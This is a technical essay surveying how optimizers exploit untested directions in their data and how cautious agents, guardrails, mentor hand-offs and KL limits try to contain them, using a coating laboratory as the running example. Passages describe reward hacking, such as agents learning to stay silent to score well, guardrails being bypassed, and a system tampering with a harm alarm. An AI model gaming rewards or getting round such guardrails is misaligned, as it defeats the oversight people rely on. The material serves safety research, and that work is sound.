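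Suppose crossing lava saves 1 point, and the robot sees a 90 percent chance that lava is harmless and a 10 percent chance that it takes away 5 points. The average loss is 0.5 points, less than the 1 point saved, so the robot crosses. Armstrong answered that Demski's threshold of one half applies only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. Human values may instead involve steep losses when something essential disappears. If lava takes away 100 points, the average loss is 10 points, and a 10 percent chance of harm is enough to keep the robot away.

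That reply works in the example, but it depends on the 10 percent and the 100 points, which the robot cannot learn from training without lava. A more powerful optimizer might also find a plan that crosses lava and gains 20 points under the other goals, and the robot would then cross again. Demski suggested that goals inferred from the same data may agree enough to prevent such sacrifices, but doubted that this was sufficient. There is less reason to expect such agreement in a direction the data never varied, since the shared data do not make the goals agree there.

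The other dispute concerned *realizability*, the assumption that the true goal is among those the AI considers. Armstrong agreed that the argument needs this assumption, and proposed to guarantee it by defining the goal as the result of a specified process for working out human preferences. The result would then be correct by definition, but the set of possible goals would have to be enormous. Demski preferred methods that do not assume realizability, partly because people may not have an exact utility function.

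A commenter on Demski's post proposed a weaker condition, that any plan unacceptable under the true goal must also be unacceptable under at least one goal on the list. This suits a planner that judges each plan by its worst score, because one unacceptable score is enough to reject the plan. A planner that averages the scores can still choose the plan if it scores well enough on the other goals, which was Demski's concern. Demski also mentioned multiplying the scores together, each raised to the power of its goal's probability, so that driving any one of them to zero would never be worthwhile.

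*AISC team report* (2023), from the research program AI Safety Camp, takes a position between these two. With ideal beliefs, averaging is the best any agent can do. But the best-looking actions usually lie outside the region where designers have much data, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior, and an error in the prior brings Goodhart's law back.

Armstrong later stated more of the conditions in *When Goodharting is optimal* (December 2019), including that the ideal reward be among the candidates and not have an unfairly low probability. The second condition is hard to meet because a prior that favors simple goals tends to penalize the complicated one people actually have. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argued that any good reason for planning around the worst case could be built into the average as a large penalty in the right place. A pure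 worst-case planner may give up unlimited value elsewhere for a tiny improvement in whichever quantity is lowest. This criticism is fair if the designers know roughly where the penalties belong. If they don't, planning around the worst case may be safer, as long as at least one candidate goal accounts for the harm.

### Harms that the model cannot represent

The same 2021 post says Goodhart problems will always remain if the model leaves out a key variable. Armstrong's example is an AI whose target depends only on world GDP and human survival. No function of those two quantities will make it care whether people are happy.

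If two plans have the same feature list, so that φ(ξ) = φ(ξ′), then they have the same reward, wᵀφ(ξ) = wᵀφ(ξ′), for every w. They therefore have the same average reward and the same worst case under any prior over w. Widening the prior doesn't change this, because any goal it adds also gives both plans the same reward.

A model's inputs can still represent a harm that nobody foresaw. Nobody at the laboratory thought of toxic vapour, but vapour appears only when the oven is hotter, and temperature is one of the model's inputs. A wide prior on how much people would like or dislike the results of a hotter oven therefore covers the vapour, even though nobody specified it. With worst-case planning and 150 °C as the reference point, the optimizer does not change the oven's temperature.

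Now suppose the optimizer can also choose a supplier for the additive, and the model includes only price and purity. One supplier's product contains lead. If it matches the others in purity and costs slightly less, the optimizer will buy it, regardless of any uncertainty about the weights on price and purity. The classifier version of Lavaland had a similar problem, because the original 50 numbers could distinguish lava from the target but the classifier's output might not.

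Including every feature anyone can measure would turn many unrepresented harms into represented ones, but it makes a wide prior hard to use. Suppose a plan changes 10,000 previously constant features by 0.1 each, and each weight has an independent N(0, τ²) prior. The standard deviation of the plan's value is

0.1 × τ × √10,000 = 10τ

With τ = 1 and a penalty of two standard deviations, the plan loses 20 points even if all the changes are harmless. Reducing that loss to 1 point requires τ = 0.05, but then a plan that changes a single dangerous feature by 3 units loses only 0.3 points, which may be too little to stop it.

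To avoid this, someone has to say which features matter. Merker and colleagues use a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task, then concentrate the prior near zero for those features. This brings in outside knowledge and keeps the robot usable, but it removes the protection from any feature the language model wrongly labels irrelevant. Armstrong argues that designers can be imprecise about what share of the variables matter, but can't omit a variable or put it in the wrong category, for example by treating something essential as something that can be gradually traded away.

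Armstrong proposes researching how an AI could add missing variables as its knowledge grows. An AI that discovers lead in this way would still have to decide how bad lead is, and a reward function written by people who never considered lead would not specify this.

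## What safety theorems for cautious optimizers assume

Several researchers have proved that a cautious optimizer will avoid disasters, or will do about as well as its data allow. These proofs also cover actions that the data never included. They are correct and consistent with the argument about the coatings, because each one rests on an assumption about the prior or the set of possible models, and that assumption determines what happens in untested directions. A laboratory that wants to apply such a theorem to an oven that has only run at 150 °C has to justify the assumption using something other than the data from its 200 coatings.

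### A penalty large enough to cover every error

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from recorded sequences of actions and rewards. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. The agent takes H steps per run and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Working backward from the last step, the algorithm uses regression to estimate each action's reward plus the value of everything that follows. It then subtracts a penalty Γ, limits the result to the possible range, and picks the action with the highest remaining value.

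Their general theorem has one condition on the penalty. With probability at least 1 − ξ, Γ must be at least as large as the regression's error for every state and action at once. The agent's expected total reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

2 Σₕ E*[Γ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where the average E* follows the states and actions of the best policy. Errors about other actions do not enter the bound. This is a real gain over an agent without a penalty, which tends to choose some rarely tried action whose few results happened to be good.

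The condition requires an error bar that is large enough everywhere, including where there are no data. Jin and colleagues prove that one exists when values are linear in a list of d features, φᵀw, with φ no longer than 1. The penalty is

Γ = κ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

Here the sum runs over the data, λ is the strength of the regression's preference for small weights, and κ is a multiplier like the one in a lower confidence bound. Let e be a direction of length 1 perpendicular to every feature vector in the data, as the temperature offset z is for the coatings. Then Λe = λe, and

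Γ(e) = κ/√λ

As with weight decay in the ensembles, the regression favors small weights and sets the weight along e to zero, so the error in that direction equals the true weight. A penalty of κ/√λ covers this error only if the true weight is no larger than κ/√λ, and no amount of data from the same process can establish that bound. In the proof, the bound comes from the definition of a linear environment, which limits the unknown parameter vectors to a length of √d. This means w is no longer than 2H√d, and the theorem requires a κ large enough to cover that length.

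Jin and colleagues call their theorem "assumption-free" (their quotation marks) because it assumes nothing about how well the data cover the possible actions. Its limit on the weights is also mild in their setting, because a reward between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. But the theorem requires a very large penalty. The prescribed multiplier is κ = c·d·H·√log(2dHK/ξ) for K recorded runs, with λ = 1 and c a constant. For one step (H = 1), three features (d = 3), ξ = 0.05 and c = 1, 20,000 coatings give κ ≈ 11.5. The penalty for a typical recipe at 150 °C is then about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. For a recipe that moves the temperature feature by only 0.1, the penalty is at least 1.15, more than the whole range, so the algorithm values that recipe at zero. With 200 coatings κ would be 9.5, so additional data make the penalty for heating slightly larger.

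An engineer who finds this too cautious can lower κ, but then the theorem no longer applies. If the best coating does need a hotter oven, the bound on the shortfall contains the same constant and never shrinks. Jin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a limited factor.

A second version of the theorem replaces linear features with a kernel, as in a Gaussian process. It assumes that the true value function's norm, which is defined by the kernel and measures how much the function varies, is below some limit. That limit appears in the formula for the penalty. Two functions can agree at 150 °C but have very different norms because of how they behave at 180 °C, so data collected only at 150 °C can't determine the limit and someone has to choose it.

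In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that has no one to ask but may abstain from acting, in a setting where the loss from a single error has no upper limit. Any algorithm that acts in the first round whatever the input can have an infinite expected loss relative to the best policy. Plaut's algorithm learns by acting only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, which in practice means on inputs not too far from familiar ones. For the coatings, a chemist would have to specify how many degrees count as "not too far".

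### Treating every first as possibly fatal

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, aim to prevent harms that nobody knows how to describe. Their agent has a countable list of world-models that each give the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions. It starts with a prior weight w(ν) > 0 for each model ν and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

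The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person. To decide whether to hand over a step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior. The mentor acts if the mentor would earn more in that world than the worst-case value plus a random margin, or if the worst-case value of every action is zero.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the oven going above 200 °C, and let μ be the true environment. Define μ_E as a world-model identical to μ until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The theorem states that, with probability at least

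1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)), where c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ)

the agent never causes E for the first time. Only the mentor can do so.

The proof has three steps. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so their posterior odds stay at the prior odds c_E. The posterior weight of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight, for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to profit from fair bets. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

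These steps require the list of models to include both the true environment and μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure that μ_E is on the list by including every model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and by restricting E to events that a program can detect within related limits. They add that any list would work if it contained ν_E for every model ν on it. A list of surrogates with linear temperature effects does not qualify, because none of them behaves normally up to 200 °C and then drops to zero.

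The denominator c_E w(μ) is w(μ_E), the prior weight of the world in which E is fatal. If that weight is one in a million and the designers accept a 1 percent chance of failure, β must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control would help, since the agent could start from the resulting posterior, which puts much more weight on μ. But c_E would not change during that period. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program and E takes 20 bits to describe, c_E stays at about one in a million.

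A world-model in which the oven passing 200 °C brings the maximum reward forever takes about as much code as the disastrous μ_E, so the two have similar prior weights. An agent that averaged over its models would weigh them against each other. This agent avoids E because it considers only the worst case, as the robot in Inverse Reward Design did.

The protection is unusually broad because designers don't have to name the harm. In the example of the additive with lead in it, the first order from a new supplier is a simple event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor even if it had never heard of lead. It would also leave the first use of a new mixing bowl to the mentor. The theorem no longer covers an event once it has happened. If the mentor cures one coating at 210 °C without trouble, "above 200 °C" has a precedent, and the theorem covers only narrower events,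 such as "above 250 °C".

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the chance of asking for help at any step tends to zero. They also show that although designers can choose β to cover any particular event, no single β covers every event. For example, if a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. An observer will therefore eventually be sure that the coin is not fair, which is an event the mentor would rarely cause.

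*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a later agent that also relies on mentors. The agent uses the epistemic uncertainty of a very general prior to recognize when optimizing is risky, and then returns control to a mentor. The paper proves that the optimizing policy does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so, and that the agent's average shortfall relative to the best mentor fades over time. It leaves computable approximations to future work, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with very simple lists of models.

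*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a similar guarantee in a different way, for large environments with irreversible mistakes. Since no state ever repeats exactly in the real world, the agent needs a measure of similarity between states to apply what it learns from the mentor in one state to another. Earlier work by Kosoy needed no such measure but assumed a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. For the coatings, a similarity measure would have to set how many degrees of heat count as one unit of additive, as feature distances did.

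### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it. They compare this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the only safe course is to rely on the member who predicts the most harm, but one can discount theories that fit worse than others.

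Their first bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory predicts. The proof relies on the posterior concentrating on the true theory. With each observation, the log odds of the true theory against a rival τ grow on average by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how differently the two predict the data.

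Suppose one theory holds that a hot oven is harmless and another that it ruins coatings. Both give the same probability to every coating cured at 150 °C, so the divergence between them is zero and data from those coatings never change their odds. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that no two theories be the same distribution over observations. A laboratory that meets this requirement has therefore already excluded one of the two theories.

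The faulty oven that cures one coating in a thousand at 160 °C meets the requirement. If the theories' predictions at 160 °C differ by one point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each coating cured at that temperature shifts the log odds toward the true theory by an average of 0.5 nats (units of natural logarithm). Averaged over all coatings, the shift is 0.0005 nats per coating. A true theory that starts at odds of 99 to 1 against would need about 9,200 coatings on average to reach even odds.

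Their second bound drops both independence and the requirement that theories differ. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory as a candidate if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability among the candidates.

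An example with two theories shows what α does. Theory A has a prior of 0.99 and predicts a 0.1 percent chance of harm from curing a coating at 180 °C. Theory B has a prior of 0.01 and predicts a 90 percent chance. Both make the same predictions at 150 °C, so measurements there leave their posterior probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01. The guardrail rejects any action with more than a 5 percent chance of harm.

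Theory B is a candidate if 0.01 ≥ α × (0.99 + 0.01), so α must be at most 0.01. With α = 0.05, the guardrail permanently excludes theory B and allows the hot oven. With α = 0.005, it keeps theory B and blocks the hot oven until someone tests it. One test at 180 °C without harm would lower theory B's probability to about 0.1 percent and remove the block, but the guardrail never allows that test.

If theory B is true, the theorem requires α to be below 0.01δ. Since δ cannot exceed 1, the theorem does not apply at α = 0.05. At α = 0.005, it guarantees the bound with a probability of just under one half, even though theory B is certain to remain a candidate in this example. A 95 percent guarantee requires an α below 0.0005. To choose α, the designers therefore need to know how improbable the true theory might have seemed to them at the start.

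The result also depends on how the designers divide up the theories. Suppose they replace theory B with ten versions, each with a prior of 0.001, in which harm begins at different temperatures between 171 and 180 °C. At α = 0.005, a version needs a probability of about 0.005 to remain a candidate, so all ten drop out and the guardrail allows the hot oven, even though the designers' total belief in harm at 180 °C is still 1 percent.

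Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on an "exploding bandit", a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of present features that are on a hidden list. The agent knows each lever's features but not the list. An episode lasts up to 25 turns but ends early if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the machine explode. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared their guardrails with one that averages the predicted harm over all theories and one that uses the hidden list.

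The results for the second bound depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died, though up to a point the agent also earned more reward. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail. The bound held more often than the theorem requires, but at large α this was because of the safer actions. When an action had a true 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated that chance.

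There are 1,024 possible lists, all with the same prior, so a 95 percent guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. At values that low, the guardrail blocks nearly every action. The experiment is also easier than a case where the data never varied in some direction, because the levers share features and pulling one usually gives evidence about others. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem and suggest that demonstrations by a mentor might reduce it.

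Their discussion of how a system records harm gives a purer case of an unvaried direction. Suppose the laboratory counts a coating as harmful when a vapour alarm sounds. One theory defines "harm" as toxic vapour, and the other defines it as the alarm sounding. While the alarm works, the two always coincide, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in the video game. The odds between the theories therefore stay at their prior value, however many coatings the laboratory tests.

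If the alarm then fails and vapour escapes, the log records no harm. The right theory, that harm means vapour, loses probability because it predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that one should not expect the right theory to prevail, even if the records have been flawless. But if α is small enough, both theories are very likely to remain candidates until the first failure. If the right theory also counts tampering with the alarm as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The designers must have included that theory in the list and given it enough prior weight, because the log will never contain evidence that favors it over the other theory.

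### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted person

A common way to restrain an optimizer is to keep it close to a policy that people trust. When developers fine-tune language models with rewards, they do this by limiting the KL divergence between the new policy and a base policy. This divergence is the log of the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the base policy's, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. It is infinite if the new policy might take an action that the base policy never would.

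The base policy is usually only a learned imitation of the trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that the restraint can then fail. Even a good imitation gives a small probability to actions the people would never take, and an optimizer can choose those actions. Its policy can then remain close to the imitation even though its divergence from the people's policy is infinite.

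More data help in familiar situations. Suppose a technician never sets the oven above 150 °C on an ordinary day. An imitator that starts with a uniform prior over the daily chance of a higher setting, then watches for n ordinary days, gives a higher setting a probability of 1/(n + 2). Choosing a higher setting then uses ln(n + 2) nats of an optimizer's divergence budget, which is 5.3 nats after 200 days and 9.9 after 20,000. Now suppose there has never been a power cut, and the imitator's prior gives a 1 percent chance that the technician would set the oven to its maximum after one. At the first power cut, choosing the maximum uses 4.6 nats, whether the imitator has watched for 200 days or 20,000.

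The theorem makes this general for an ideal imitator whose prior favors short programs. Let E be any event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose divergence from the imitation, in bits, is at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. U is the reward being maximized, v is the value the policy must exceed, ξ is the probability the imitation assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The amount of training data is not one of the terms.

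The proof reuses Cohen and Hutter's construction. For every model of the technician, there is another that behaves identically until E and then maximizes reward. The second model needs about Δ more bits of code, so it has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of the first, and that ratio stays the same until E happens. In the earlier paper, the agent planned for the worst case, so a hypothesis that the data could not test made it more cautious. Here, the imitation averages over all models, so a hypothesis of the same kind gives reward-maximizing behavior some probability, and the optimizer can select that behavior.

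Simple unprecedented events run out as the data grow, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Limiting the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes) instead would not help, because the optimizer would then raise the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward, even when the imitation is perfect.

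The experiment used the language model Mixtral as the base policy. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, whom Mixtral also played, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's divergence from the base policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (word pieces). The agents learned to say almost nothing, because a silent student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came early, from the switch to silence, and staying silent added little. With 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more turns into the conversation.

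With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can settle on behavior that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the unoptimized model over the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time.

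The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that an optimizer can push an imitation into simple behavior with a small, one-time increase in divergence, and that a limit on total divergence does not prevent this. However, the silence did not depend on an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. As the paper acknowledges, silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the link between high reward and short programs remains untested.

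Their repair uses the same candidate set as the second harm bound. The imitation gives each action the lowest probability that any candidate model gives it, instead of averaging the candidates. These probabilities add up to less than one when the candidates disagree, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is always a candidate. When it is, the cautious imitation never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so an optimizer within a given budget of the imitation is within the same budget of those people. For example, if they would never set the oven to its maximum after a power cut, the optimizer cannot do so either.

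The guarantee therefore depends on α and the prior. If the true model of the technician has a prior weight of 0.01 and a rival has 0.99, an α of 0.05 removes the true model in any situation where the two have not yet differed, as it removed theory B. A small enough α keeps the true model but leads to more requests for help. An earlier result limits these requests, since the cube of the probability of asking has a finite sum over infinite time. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the cautious imitation. They suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations. An ensemble whose members all started with small temperature weights would not cover them all.

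### Safety relative to the posterior

The research organization LawZero has continued this program with Scientist AI, a system designed to predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* motivates the design partly by warning that an optimizer can find "false treasures" that exist only in an overconfident model. The paper proposes approximating the Bayesian posterior to prevent this, but in directions the training data never varied, the posterior is only as uncertain as the prior.

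In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. The bound covers harms that would require many coordinated underestimates of risk to get past a guardrail. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training favors some over others, and C is how much training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

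Unlike the earlier results, this theorem addresses deception that arises inside the predictor. But it measures danger by the posterior P_n rather than by the true probabilities. The paper leaves open whether P_n reflects the relevant hazards, calling this "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

In the two-theory example, an honest predictor averages the theories and predicts a 1 percent chance of harm from curing at 180 °C. The proposed guardrail compares the log odds of harm from curing with those from doing nothing. If doing nothing carries a 0.1 percent chance of harm, the difference is 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 3 would allow the curing. But if theory B is true, the real chance of harm is 90 percent, even though the predictor has matched P_n perfectly.

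Two of the paper's other requirements do not close this gap. The first is that the data become fully informative in the limit, meaning that one could learn as much from them as from all *observable* facts. Observable facts are those that the data collection has some chance of recording, plus whatever follows from them. If nobody ever cures a coating at 180 °C, its durability at that temperature is not observable unless it can be deduced from facts that are. The second requirement is that every future event share its causal mechanism with some past event. Durability at 180 °C may well share a mechanism with durability at 150 °C, in the sense that both are given by one function of additive and temperature. But knowing that the function stays the same over time does not tell us its value at a temperature nobody has tried.

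A predictor trained on the scientific literature would have data on many hot ovens, leaving far fewer directions unvaried than if it were trained on one laboratory's data. The directions still unvaried would include technologies nobody has yet operated. For these, the paper calls for a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favors short descriptions. But a short description is not evidence that a new process is safe, and if two theories fit the same data, the shorter one may leave out the harm.

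## Varying the direction, or staying out of it

If a laboratory does not know how a hotter oven affects a coating, it can cure one at a higher temperature to find out. If that is too expensive or dangerous, it can stop the optimizer from changing the temperature, or have someone check every proposed change before relying on it.

### What one probe is worth

If σ = τ = 1 in the coating regression and the 200 coatings have determined every parameter except the temperature slope c, then one coating cured at 180 °C, where z = 3, adds z²/σ² = 9 to the precision of c. The variance of c falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the error bar at 180 °C falls from 3 points to 0.95. If the oven's temperature varied by only 0.1 °C around 150 °C, the laboratory would need 90,000 coatings to gain the same precision.

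The probe can also reveal a bad prior. With τ = 0.1 and τ = 10, the two laboratories' error bars for c differed by a factor of 100, and testing one coating cured at 180 °C reduces that factor to 3.5. If ten degrees really add one point, that coating will on average last 3 points longer than the same recipe cured at 150 °C. The first laboratory expected no difference, give or take 1.04 points including noise, so a 3-point difference would be nearly three standard deviations from its prediction and a good reason to doubt its prior.

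Young's bound for the coin example also shows how quickly repeated probes work. If all k new examples have X = 1, it becomes

(U₀/2) ρ²ᵏ ≤ U(k) ≤ ρᵏ

With 10 percent label noise, ρ is 0.6 and U₀ is 0.368 nats. After five probes, between 0.0011 and 0.078 nats of epistemic uncertainty remain. Calculating it directly with Bayes' rule gives 0.146 nats after one probe and 0.013 after five.

### Choosing where to probe

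A common rule in active learning is to choose the measurement, or probe, expected to reveal the most about the unknowns. Young shows that this can waste a probe. The corrected rule picks the probe Z with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the prediction. This reduction is the difference given earlier, I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D), with J now standing for all the unknowns. The subtracted term is what the probe would still reveal about the unknowns if the outcome Y were already known.

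Suppose humidity was also recorded but never varied, and the laboratory gives its effect per unit a N(0, 10²) prior. The laboratory wants to predict durability at 180 °C and the usual humidity. A coating cured at 150 °C with one extra unit of humidity would provide ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats of information about the unknowns, while a coating cured at 180 °C would provide ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats. The common rule therefore picks the humid coating, even though it provides no information about the effect of heat. Under the corrected rule, the humid coating scores zero and the coating cured at 180 °C scores 0.83 nats.

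Both terms still depend on the prior. With τ = 0.1, testing the hot coating is worth only 0.003 nats under the corrected rule, so a laboratory that wrongly believes temperature hardly matters will see almost no reason to test it. Reserving some probes for unvaried directions therefore makes sense, regardless of the surrogate's estimate of their value.

### Many directions need many probes

Suppose m inputs never varied and their slopes have independent N(0, τ²) priors. Each probe supplies one equation about the m slopes. With fewer than m probes, some direction among these inputs is perpendicular to every probe, and the standard deviation of the slope along it stays at τ. Even a linear model therefore needs probes in m independent directions to reduce its uncertainty in every direction. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, states the general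 requirement in terms of the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the data's features. If the data lie along a line, the perpendicular direction is uncovered and that eigenvalue is zero.

How the probes are arranged also matters. With 40 unvaried inputs and σ = τ = 1, changing a different input by one unit in each of 40 coatings halves the variance of every slope. Moving all 40 inputs up or down by one unit in every coating, in a balanced pattern, reduces each variance to 1/41, because every coating then carries information about every slope. This works only if the inputs' effects add up. A model of m inputs that also allows curvature and interactions between pairs has m(m + 3)/2 coefficients for them, which is 860 when m is 40.

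Curvature makes probing harder even in one direction. If we add a term d z² to the coating model, with a N(0, 1) prior on d, one coating at 180 °C still lowers the error bar at 180 °C from 9.5 points to 0.99, but lowers the one at 120 °C only from 9.5 to 5.7. In the linear model, the same coating would have left an error bar of 0.95 at both temperatures.

A laboratory might prefer to test only the optimizer's latest proposal, refit the surrogate and repeat. Each test removes at most one unvaried direction. If there are 40 such directions at the start and the surrogate is a linear ensemble of five members, then after 35 tests the optimizer can still find a direction in which all five members predict the same false gain.

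### Randomizing inputs while collecting data

The laboratory could have avoided most of this by varying the oven temperature at random while it studied the additive. With a standard deviation of 10 °C, the original 200 coatings would have reduced c's contribution to the error bar at 180 °C to 0.21 points, and they would have been almost as informative about the additive, provided the surrogate included temperature. The drawback is that some coatings turn out worse. If durability peaks at 150 °C and falls quadratically, by half a point at ten degrees on either side, the average coating loses half a point. Drawing the temperature at random also keeps it from following another input, as the hardener followed the additive.

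The laboratory can randomize an input without understanding it. It needs a list of the settings the optimizer will control, which is usually much easier to write than a list of everything that could go wrong. But randomization covers only the range the laboratory tries, so a temperature spread of 10 °C would reveal little about charring at 250 °C.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) provides some evidence from scheduling, where an offline learner did well after training on random schedules. To check whether randomness itself was responsible, the experimenters also trained it on schedules from standard rules with some random choices mixed in. Only the mixture with the largest gap in coverage did significantly worse than purely random data (p = 0.006). With more random choices, both the coverage gap and the performance difference shrank. According to the paper, broad coverage helps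 most when each region also contains enough data.

Engineers have long had an exact form of this requirement in adaptive control, the design of controllers that adjust their own parameters while running. Early work on aircraft autopilots motivated much of the field. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, define a signal vector φ as *persistently exciting* if there are positive constants T and α such that

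∫ φ(r)φ(r)ᵀ dr ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every starting time t

Here φ holds the signals that the unknown parameters multiply, and I is the identity matrix. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives an equivalent condition that the average of |φᵀw| over every window must exceed a fixed positive level for every unit vector w. In the coating data, this average is zero when w points along z.

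According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for the estimated parameters to converge to the true ones. A controller can perform well without it. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) likewise warns that the prediction error can shrink to zero even when the parameters are wrong. Similarly, a surrogate that predicts durability perfectly at 150 °C can be wrong about how temperature affects durability.

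Good performance of this kind can end suddenly. In an example that Annaswamy and Fradkov describe, a controller holds an output y at 1 by adjusting two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. If the system's own two constants are both 1, the output follows

y(next) = (1 − θ₁) y + θ₂

While y stays at 1, the data can show only that θ₁ and θ₂ are equal. The pairs (1, 1) and (2.1, 2.1) both hold the output at 1, but with the second pair any small deviation reverses sign and grows by 10 percent at each step. Disturbances can push the parameters along the line θ₁ = θ₂ until the output starts to swing widely. The swings supply the missing variation, the parameters readjust, and the output settles until the next burst.

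Excitation deliberately disturbs a system that is working, so a controller must probe enough to learn well without probing so much that it controls poorly. Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name *dual control*.

### Keeping the search inside the support

If the laboratory cannot collect new data, it can fix the oven at 150 °C and let the optimizer choose only the additive. The surrogate's error bar on temperature then no longer matters, but the laboratory gives up whatever a different temperature would have gained, such as the 3 points at 180 °C in the earlier example. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coefficient that measures how poorly a dataset covers the situations the best policy would reach. When the coefficient is infinite, as it is here if the best coating needs a hotter oven, improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

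The restriction has to match the data's support, so if the recipes include hardener, the optimizer must keep it at half the amount of additive. A trust region, which permits small departures from the data, recovers some of the possible gain, but the data can't show how far is safe, so someone has to judge. If a 10 °C change can lose 5 points, a limit of 1 °C keeps the loss to half a point.

None of this constrains an input that the dataset leaves out, such as the lead in one supplier's additive. The strictest restriction is to repeat one of the 200 existing coatings with the same supplier and process. That also protects against unrecorded inputs as long as they don't change, but it rules out any improvement over the best coating so far.

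Restricting an optimizer to the range of its data excludes fewer designs if randomization has first widened that range. For example, if the laboratory has varied the oven between 130 and 170 °C, a restricted optimizer can use that whole range. Kim and colleagues call offline optimization a "zero-round" version of active learning and suggest combining the two by first using the measurement budget on promising and uncertain designs, then searching the resulting dataset offline.

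### Letting measurements decide

A less restrictive policy lets the optimizer propose anything, but sends proposals outside the support to a person or an experiment. The novelty flags described earlier can trigger this. Ma and Zhao study when the experiment can safely be skipped. Their basic rule is that predictions may influence what to try next, but every certified conclusion must rest on real measurements. They prove that under this rule, a bad surrogate can waste measurements but cannot make a certificate wrong more often than its stated error rate. They also construct a case where a search that treats its own predictions as measurements always certifies the worse of two candidates, without making any real measurements.

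Measuring every proposal may be too expensive, so they designed an audit that imitates the way people will use the surrogate:

1. Draw a pool of M candidates and let the surrogate pick its favorite, the champion.
2. Measure the champion.
3. Repeat this at least (2/ρ) ln(1/δ) times, which is 120 times for ρ = δ = 0.05.
4. Take the measured value with rank 2ρ times the number of rounds, counting from the lowest, as the floor. With 120 rounds, this is the 12th smallest.

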